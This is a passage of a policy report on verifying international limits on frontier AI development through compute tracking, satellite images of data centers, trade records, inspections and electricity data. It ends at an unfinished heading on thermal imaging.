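# Verifying limits on AI development with conventional intelligence, trade records and inspections

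## What has to be verified, and with which tools

Verification means checking whether another party to an agreement is keeping it. In nuclear arms control, states photograph each other's weapons sites from orbit and admit inspectors to their own. Several research and advocacy groups have proposed similar agreements for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and most of these proposals would control the hardware that developers need. A government that signed such an agreement would want to know whether a rival was cheating, and even without an agreement it might want to know what the rival was building.

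Conventional verification methods include satellite images, electricity data, chip counts, trade records, inspections and human sources. They need no special monitoring technology inside the chips or the models. Intelligence agencies, customs services and nuclear inspectors have used such methods for decades. How well these methods work for AI depends on what evidence an AI project leaves.

### Why most proposals monitor compute

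An AI model is made using data, algorithms and compute (calculating capacity). Data and algorithms leave a verifier little to search for, because an engineer can copy them onto a drive and memorize the best ideas. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

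AI chips supply compute. They are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for monitoring compute. A large training run, the long calculation that produces a model, often needs thousands of chips in a big building with a heavy power supply, which outsiders can look for. Chips are physical objects, so governments can keep them from particular users. Their capacity is measurable, so negotiators can set a numerical limit on it. A few firms dominate the key steps of chip production.

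Production of advanced AI chips is so concentrated that a verifier who wants to track new chips has few factories to monitor. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and that three firms make the fast memory AI chips depend on.

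The weakness in this argument is that compute is only a proxy for a model's abilities, which are what a treaty would aim to limit. Better algorithms extract the same abilities from fewer chips, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Both trends push an agreement toward limits that smaller and less conspicuous facilities could break. Research can also continue under a cap on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses that gap, noting that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people at present can advance the frontier.

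Existing laws that use compute limits leave open how to verify them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Regulators get that total from the developer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the EU, US and UK approaches had an independent technical way to confirm such figures.

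### Units, and one worked example

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a cluster of 100,000 has a maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second. It never sustains that rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. *From Chips to Grids*, a study of AI and electricity by the European think tank interface, gives 30–40% as typical utilization for clusters with many customers. At 40%, the cluster delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. At 30%, the same run would take 39 days.

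As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW), but the actual figure can be higher or lower. The cloud company SMC measured an average of 9.5 kilowatts for a server holding eight H100s, or roughly 12 MW for 10,000 chips. Cooling and electrical losses add to this, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts a whole facility's power 20–50% above that of its computing equipment. Newer chips need less power for the same computing work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents needing over 10 gigawatts, or around 7 MW per 10,000. A verifier who estimates chip counts from power use should expect to be wrong by half or more unless the chip type is known.

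A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in recent treaty proposals, and the outright bans on training runs start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The arithmetic above turns each of those limits into a physical object that somebody would have to find:

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Approximate power | Where the limit appears |
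|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | Lowest proposed ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | One proposed ban; the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | The worked example |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | Highest proposed bans |

A violator willing to train for longer needs fewer chips than this, because a run ten times as long needs a tenth of the hardware. The proposal with the lowest ban threshold would also monitor chip stocks as small as 16 H100s, which is two servers.

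### Three problems for the verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the rule that any stock of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under some system of control. They derive three separate problems from this rule. The verifier must ensure that chips already under control do no forbidden work, ensure that new chips go from the factory only to controlled sites, and find any existing chips that their owners left out of the initial declaration.

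The better the verifier tracks new chips, the less it has to search for hidden ones. If tracking keeps new chips from reaching secret sites, the verifier has to search only once, when the agreement begins, but otherwise it has to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for unknown sites the most likely of the three tasks to fail as thresholds drop. Small facilities look like ordinary buildings, and they estimate that detection gets much worse below about 10,000 H100-equivalents even when nobody is trying to hide. They see cutting power to the building as a reliable last resort for chips under control, and halting production at the few factories that matter as the equivalent for new chips. There is no such fallback for a site nobody has found. Yet when they sorted the measures in eight existing proposals, they found that the proposals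 focused mostly on chips already under control.

The analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and does not address how the United States and China would check that each other's domestic enforcement was honest, which is probably the hardest part of any real agreement.

How much compute could stay hidden is disputed. Plan A, a proposed international deal to slow AI development under mutual verification, estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that owners could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about it. The remaining 1% of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000, enough for the 10^26 run in about 19 days if a single owner could assemble or link them. Plan A's response is that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is a fair answer if the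 agreement is meant to stop a rival from pulling ahead, but a poor one if it is meant to stop anyone from exceeding the limit at all.

### Which methods serve which problem, and who must agree

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whether they need the suspected state's cooperation. The first class is "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a state can use without the suspected state's approval. The second class needs access to the suspected state's sites, and the third needs rules about chip design. The table below combines these classes with Koopmanschap and Barten's three problems, for conventional methods only.

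| Method | Problem it mainly serves | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Finding hidden chips | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | Finding hidden chips | The state that controls the airspace |
| Electricity records | Finding hidden chips | The utility, unless a spy supplies them |
| Recruited agents and intercepted communications | All three | Nobody's |
| Whistleblowers | All three | Nobody's, if staff can reach the verifier safely |
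| Staff interviews | All three | The host state |
| Customs, sales and financial records | Tracking new chips | Exporting and transit states, banks and sellers |
| Factory inspections and production counts | Tracking new chips | The states that host the factories |
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Keeping monitored chips within the rules | The host state |
| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | Finding hidden chips | The host state |

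Several of these placements are debatable. Wasil and colleagues count electricity monitoring as a national technical means, reasoning that a state could obtain grid data through espionage, while Koopmanschap and Barten class it as dependent on the utility. Koopmanschap and Barten also list short-notice inspections among the checks on monitored chips, although an inspector who visits an undeclared warehouse is looking for hidden chips.

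Tracking new chips often depends on the consent of a third country. A verifier counting chips as they leave TSMC's factories needs help from Taiwan and TSMC, and the suspected state has no veto. This is a large part of chip tracking's appeal, but it lasts only as long as the suspected state cannot make good chips at home.

An agreement can also strengthen the methods a state uses alone, for example by including a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors. Wasil and colleagues point to the START nuclear treaties as a model for this promise.

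A state that consents to inspections risks revealing more than its chip count. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated ten methods for checking exported chips. On-site inspection was the only one to combine the top rating for effectiveness with an established track record, and the only one they rated fully "invasive". States have disagreed before about how much inspection to accept. According to *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 War on the Rocks article on arms control and AI, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate, not a figure from seismologists, and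 the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### What on-chip monitoring and workload checks would add

An inspector can count the chips in a declared data center but cannot tell what they are calculating, and technical monitoring would fill that gap. On-chip metering would count the operations each chip performs. Workload checks would confirm that a declared training job is the one that ran, for example by repeating part of it in a data center that both sides trust. These tools are not ready to deploy. Ansari considers on-chip metering plausible but says it has no working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development followed by about 4 more years before enough chips would carry it. Software that recognizes AI training from power and network readings has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it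 against an operator who disguises the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gathered expert views that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for a hardware system useful between rival states, to impossibility. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about devices attached outside the chip, which they think might take as little as several months of focused effort. Until such tools exist, an agreement to pause training would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay off, because a verifier does not need to know what a data center is calculating if it has no power. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong by David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, makes the same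 argument.

### What the surveys concluded, and on what grounds

Wasil and colleagues wrote the earliest of the four main surveys, in August 2024. They concluded that national technical means were a valuable starting point that could plausibly reveal large AI facilities and odd patterns in power use, imports and payments. They expected a determined state to try to avoid detection by using underground sites, shell companies and smaller installations, and they relied on a combination of methods to cover the weaknesses of each.

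Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more skeptical about searching for secret data centers. They preferred to track chips, because the supply chain is narrow and distributed training could let many modest sites act as one large one. Their most useful conclusion for conventional verification is that access can often substitute for technology. Given permission, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, while most of the other approaches in the paper need years of research first.

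Researchers disagree most sharply about how far verification can rely on people inside AI projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical and three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They regard the human layers as the closest to ready and think that each layer, in its full form, could verify compliance by itself. They also concede that it is unclear how well whistleblowing works, because that depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues agree that states could set up such schemes comparatively quickly, but consider them too unreliable for an agreement to depend on. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information only as supplements.

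Harack and colleagues distinguish most firmly between what states can verify now and what they could verify later. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. In their account, satellites and spies cannot give a state reliable, continuing knowledge of what a rival's data centers compute, but they can make it dangerous for the rival to leave a site off its declaration.

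All four surveys rest mostly on analogy and expert judgment. Wasil and colleagues combined a literature review with informal interviews, and say their process was not systematic. Their case for electricity monitoring, for instance, relies on economists' comparisons of China's power consumption with its reported growth. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews, and Scher and Thiergart describe their feasibility estimates as rough. The groups also overlap. Scher and Miles Brundage, a co-author of the Baker survey, both co-wrote the Harack survey, and Baker, Brundage, Harack and Scher all joined the expert roundtable behind the UN brief. The surveys' agreement that inspections could begin soon, or that chips are the right thing to track, is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from four independent groups.

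## Satellite and aerial images of data centers

Outside researchers have already used satellite photography to study dozens of the world's largest AI data centers, so the case for using it in verification rests on results as well as on analogy with arms control. Most of those results come from Epoch AI, which has run a public census of large AI data centers since November 2025.

### How analysts find a site

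Epoch AI's analysts usually have a lead on a data center's location before they look at images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts as starting points. In one case, the team had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. The team also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus complex in Ohio.

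A combination of three features distinguishes a modern AI data center from a factory or warehouse. Its chips give off so much heat that it needs cooling equipment outside, visible as rectangular units with fans on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid, although in China the substation often has its own roof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by a trained image analyst, adds that a building of the right size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

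Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Analysts need pixels of about 50 centimeters to recognize generators and substations, and 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on each cooling unit.

Permits provide details that images don't show. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Publication varies by local government and far more by country, so permits would help a verifier least when studying a secretive rival.

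### One site, from cleared land to chip count

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia illustrates the procedure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records land clearing in October 2023, after an official ceremony. By February 2025 Building 1 was structurally complete. In June 2025 an image showed colored smears on some of its cooling fans. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces, and the analysts concluded that the building was running. In March 2026 water vapor hung over Building 1's cooling towers but not over Building 4, where a crane was still at work. Epoch AI counted Building 4 as operational only in May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Building 5 followed in August.

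The next step turns equipment into power. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans, then estimate the capacity of each unit from a statistical fit to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and the network)

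IT power means the power of the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that the campus could support up to 286 MW of IT equipment for AI. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the work, reports two cross-checks, a substation that can supply 304 MW and backup generators that can supply 230 MW. Epoch AI then multiplied each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the surrounding development zone, which reduces the total for four buildings from 286 MW to roughly 217 MW. The three buildings running by August 2026 account for 170 MW.

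No image shows which chips are inside, so the analysts inferred them from Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, together equal to about 81,000 H100s. The rule of thumb of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents would have given 170,000, about twice as many, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's. For the same reason, Horinger has about 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2, the Memphis site with the most compute in the census, but only 7% of its compute.

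The Horinger estimate thus relies on an occupancy rate and a sales record as well as photographs. Huawei had announced the project, so the case shows that analysts can measure a known campus, but not whether they would have found this one without the announcement.

### How far off the estimates can be

Manufacturers' specifications imply that the true cooling capacity could be double Epoch AI's estimate or half of it, because images don't show how hard the operator runs the fans. Errors in practice have been smaller. On one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW at the standard industry conversion. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as a known number of chips, its model's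 estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. The group expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it tuned the model partly on those reference values, so errors on unfamiliar sites may be larger.

Misidentifying equipment causes worse mistakes. When the team applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The analysts caught the error because the estimate was so implausible, and they might have missed a smaller one.

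It helps to have several independent estimates of a data center's power. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, Epoch AI had six estimates of power per building, some from direct reports and some from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The largest uncertainty is which chips a building holds. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assigns each of the campus's five existing or planned buildings 79 MW of IT power. One of them has 210.5 MW of cooling, but installed cooling only sets an upper limit on the computing load. The building that opened in April 2024 holds an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents, the one that opened in mid-2026 holds 111,000, and the last, expected in mid-2028, should hold about 400,000. Buildings with equal power can therefore differ tenfold in compute. Verifying a treaty limit on compute would require knowing the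 chip generation, while a limit on megawatts would allow more compute every year as chips improve.

### Checking what owners announce

Images are most useful for checking a claim that someone has already made. Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states report and to plan its visits. The Federation of American Scientists tried the same approach on two data centers but did not attempt a census of data centers. It illustrated its guide to visible features with images of other sites, including an Alibaba data center in Zhangbei, China.

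In October 2024, the builder Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. The company first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026.

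The second case comes closer to catching a violation. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, but by April 2025 photographs from a chartered plane showed 35. After public complaints the company began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it obtained approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders were able to detect the excess and confirm the reduction from images, but the site's location was already known.

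An aircraft or drone can resolve details a few centimeters across and photograph a building at an angle, which helps where a satellite image is ambiguous, but it still records only the exterior. The Memphis flight took place in the United States, which lets private planes photograph a company's property. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states are the actors most likely to run large hidden facilities, and a government can close its airspace to foreign aircraft. Flying over a suspected state's territory therefore requires a treaty right or a covert mission.

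Satellite images have practical limits too, at least for a verifier without its own satellites. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost about $144 million. Sellers offer old images more readily than new ones, clouds can hide a site for long periods, and users of free images can't choose the date or resolution. Epoch AI based its account of Horinger on seven high-resolution images and its account of Omaha on five, with free low-resolution images in between. Such a record can date a building's opening to within a few months but cannot show what happened there in a particular week.

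### What the census covers

Epoch AI's census focuses on the largest sites, mostly those that began operating in 2024 or later, and includes planned sites only once construction has started. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported in November 2025 that the census covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten also used. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the census covered 44% by September 2026, across 86 sites. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. A late-2026 version of the census lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

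Coverage tripled in about a year while the team widened its search beyond the United States. This suggests that limited search effort, more than difficulty seeing the sites, had been holding back the count of very large sites. Two of the Chinese entries are Horinger and a campus belonging to the operator VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents for the VNET campus.

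Most of the other half of the world's AI compute has not been counted, but that doesn't mean it is hidden. Some of it is in older buildings that the census leaves out, and Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. The sites in the census average about 157 MW. A limit of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a site of about 10 MW, and the census has almost no evidence about sites of that size.

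It also offers little evidence about owners who want to hide their data centers, since nearly every entry began with public information. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may be too generic to stand out. It considers automated detection still mostly an idea.

### A small test of automated search

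Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites, and their optimism depends on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one was a small university cluster.

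This supports the claim that a program can pick out large data centers, and it suggests that the task gets harder somewhere below 10 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it does not show exactly where that happens. The classifier missed all four small sites, but its true detection rate for such sites could still be as high as about 50%. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites it found. Even if it found 20 out of 20, for instance, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

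They also give no false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program wrongly labeled as data centers. For a search of a whole country, this is the more important omission. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100-equivalent figure rests on this single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can.

### Why small sites disappear

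There is a physical reason to expect detection to weaken with size, and it does not depend on any classifier. Smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared manufacturers' designs with a 2018 US government survey of commercial buildings:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How common similar equipment is in the United States |
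|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall arrays of cooling towers, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have any cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or pad | 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, including hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-meter container | 43% of commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning of this kind |

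A 10 MW data center needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are common on buildings ten times that size, 43% of which have them, but a full array beside such a small building looks unusual. The equipment of a 1 MW data center does not look unusual, and a 0.1 MW data center is a shipping container with air conditioning.

A cluster that small can still matter. A hundred H100s could complete a run at the lowest proposed limit in about 290 days.

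### Too many suspects

Suppose a country has a million buildings that might house a covert project, and ten of them do. A program finds all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, producing about 10,010 suspects, of which one in a thousand is real. Inspectors who can visit 50 sites a year would need 200 years to check them all. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, they would still need 20 years. To limit the false alarms to one year's work, the program could wrongly flag no more than one building in 20,000. Confirming that rate would take a test on about 60,000 ordinary buildings with no false alarms.

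Fifty visits a year would also be far more than the three or seven that negotiators argued over in 1963.

This problem is manageable for large sites because analysts can check the images again before anyone visits. At ten minutes per image, one person could review 10,000 suspected sites in about a year. Most would turn out to be factories or hospitals without the row of generators and the substation expected at a large data center. A second look helps much less with 1 MW sites, whose chillers look like a hotel's.

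Adding another source of evidence, such as grid data, should shrink the list further, but probably by less than if the checks were independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten treat them. If images and power records were independent, their error rates would multiply, and two 1% filters would leave about 100 false suspects out of a million. But hospitals, hotels and supermarkets appear in Koopmanschap and Barten's examples both of buildings with ordinary chillers and of buildings with steady power demand, so the same innocent buildings would often fail both checks.

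### What concealment changes

The discussion so far has assumed that owners aren't hiding their data centers. Concealment makes the outward signs of a data center, especially its cooling equipment, harder to see. A verifier who can't see the fans has less reason to suspect the building and can't use them to estimate its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an owner actively hides, nobody could fully rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

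Amazon's standard data center, an ordinary commercial design, has a weaker signature because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design. The group expects it to become less practical as each rack of chips draws more power, which would make hiding harder over time. Better chips make hiding easier, because they fit the same compute into a smaller building.

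A verifier who becomes suspicious of a finished building can look back at archived images of its construction. The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, and a satellite may photograph a site many times in that period. Pictures of the foundations sometimes show how the owner planned to arrange the racks. An owner would therefore have to hide the construction as well as the finished building. Archived images are less useful for a small cluster inside an existing office or industrial building, where there may have been no visible construction.

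### Whose chips, and for what purpose

Finding a data center does not reveal who uses it. AI companies rent much of their compute, often under secret contracts. Epoch AI knows that Google owns the chips in Omaha but marks its guess that Google DeepMind uses them as "speculative". At Horinger, it attributes the chips to Huawei. Cottier and Bye think that the campus probably serves many kinds of customers. Their evidence that much of it is for AI comes from Huawei documents describing servers designed mainly for training and running large models. The images provide a partial clue, since the west and south zones have the dense cooling that AI needs and the north zone does not.

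Photographs also cannot distinguish a training run from a data center answering users' questions, since the chips give off heat either way. The Federation of American Scientists cites a late 2024 argument by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Epoch AI's later results are a fairly good rebuttal on power capacity, but images still reveal little about chip type.

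Images would be more useful for checking that a declared site has stopped work. Spinning fans and water vapor are evidence that the site is still operating. Their absence is weaker evidence that it has stopped, because an image captures one moment and an operator could run the machines between satellite passes. The Federation of American Scientists considers images better suited to following construction than operations, and the Horinger record supports this view. Analysts who studied the site could date each new roof with some confidence, but they had to rely on blurred fans, vapor and parked cars to decide whether a finished building was working.

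## Electricity use, heat and other physical signals

Once its chips are running, a data center draws electricity day and night, turns nearly all of it into heat, makes noise and exchanges data with the outside world. A verifier could in principle measure all of these, but would need the host government's help to measure several of them.

| Signal | Who can measure it, and from where | Does the host have to cooperate? |
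|---|---|---|
| Electrical load | The utility or grid operator, at the meter or substation | Yes, unless a spy supplies the records |
| Waste heat | Anyone with access to thermal satellite images | No |
| Exhaust from the site's own generators | Operators of satellites that sense air pollution | No |
| Noise, vibration and electromagnetic emissions | A team with sensors near the building | Yes, unless the team works covertly |
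| Network traffic | Internet carriers, on the lines outside the site | Yes, unless an agency intercepts the lines |

### Steady loads and the customers that resemble them

Power monitoring means searching utility records for customers whose demand is high and nearly constant, like a data center's. Koopmanschap and Barten note that most commercial buildings use much less power at night than by day.

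A training run also needs roughly the same energy regardless of its speed. The 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example, at 10 MW for 29 days, uses about 7 gigawatt-hours, as much as 645 average American homes use in a year. A developer with a tenth of the chips would take 290 days and use about the same energy. Annual totals would capture both runs equally well, but the slow one would look like an ordinary 1 MW customer, and there are far more of those than 10 MW customers.

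Customers with similar records at 10 MW include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital campuses and ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim warned that the first range was probably an undercount because it missed Chinese sites and data centers that companies run for themselves.

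The bottom of that range now looks much too low. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 American hyperscale sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025, checked against satellite images and excluding cryptocurrency mines. Some of them may draw less than 10 MW, but 403 is still more than the lower bound for the whole world.

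The size of an electrical load can't identify an AI site, even at 10 MW. Hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses can also draw 1 MW, and the United States alone has millions of customers that draw about 0.1 MW. A list of large loads would still help a verifier who could account for each customer on it. A smelter ships aluminum and a hospital treats patients, so a customer with no visible product or service would be suspicious. Checking every customer this way is feasible for a few thousand but not for millions.

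Power records are more useful at a site the verifier already knows. Wasil and colleagues suggest using metered energy to estimate the FLOP performed, though they expect rough measurements to catch only large violations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably distinguish training from permitted work if a state were trying to deceive the verifier. Confirming that a site stays switched off is much easier, and a meter can do it continuously.

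### Who holds the records

Even the US government lacks comprehensive data on how much power the country's data centers use. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW and above. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and acknowledges that no existing source fully measures these sites' consumption. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, so a foreign verifier could see the national total but not where the sites are.

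Federal regulators have also approved a rule requiring utilities to report loads of 50 MW and above to a registry, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. That cutoff is high for the limits in the treaty proposals, because a site just below it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months.

In Texas, companies' willingness to answer has depended on who asked and who would see the answers. Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, reported that fewer than a third responded to a state survey about water use. The governor then ordered a broader audit of energy and water, and 95% of the projects replied. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), ERCOT, the state's grid operator, asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers,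 including coordinates. By early December, six had indicated they were open to it. A foreign verifier would have no more access than the public unless the host government agreed to share what it had collected.

### The EIA's search for cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines are a fair comparison for AI data centers because both are buildings full of specialized computers that run around the clock. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2024) lists 137 mines in the United States, found through trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and mining firms' replies to letters from members of Congress. The methods it describes do not include searching utility records for steady, round-the-clock demand.

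The EIA's list of 137 cryptocurrency mines had large gaps. The agency knew the maximum power of only 101 mines, which totaled 10,275 MW, and both the location and capacity of only 52. (Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the 10,275 MW to all 137.) The 101 mines average about 100 MW each, so the search was probably much better at finding big sites than small ones. The EIA attributed the gaps to the range of mine sizes, from single workstations to giant warehouses, the millions of other electricity customers, and miners' habit of moving to wherever power is cheap. Two of the largest mines, each able to draw up to 500 MW, occupy the site of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, where their steady load replaced the smelter's.

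The analysts calculated that the known mines would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year at 80% utilization. They checked this against an independent estimate of 25 to 91 terawatt-hours for the United States, derived from a Cambridge University index of Bitcoin's global electricity use. The two figures are compatible, but the width of that range equals a continuous load of about 7,500 MW, enough for 750 data centers of 10 MW. Even this loose check was possible only because Bitcoin has a public ledger, which AI training lacks, that lets anyone estimate how much computation the whole network performs.

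Power data helped once the analysts knew where to look. Press and company reports had linked cryptocurrency mining to five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. EIA records showed that generation at these plants rose sharply from 2021, and that the plants used a growing share of it on site. A verifier could test a suspicion about a particular site in the same way if the host published output plant by plant.

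The EIA then obtained emergency approval in January 2024 for a mandatory monthly survey of miners. An industry group and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on 22 February, and the parties settled on 1 March, according to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024). The EIA dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the responses, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US DOE cancels plan to survey crypto miners electricity use, deletes data*.

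Little of the EIA's approach would work in a state that withholds its grid data. Nearly every source the EIA used depended on a free press, on companies with investors to inform, or on a legislature that could write to those companies. A covert government project would have none of these, and the verifier would have no legal power to demand a meter reading. The case is better evidence of how well each government could police the companies on its own territory, which a treaty would also require. It suggests that a government can find most of the very large sites from open sources but will struggle to complete the list without compulsory reporting.

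China's experience suggests that compulsion also has limits. The government banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) cites an estimate that China still had 21% of Bitcoin mining that December. Some miners reportedly kept operating illegally. It is unclear from the estimate whether officials failed to find the mines or did not look very hard, and either possibility would worry a treaty partner.

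### Heat seen from orbit

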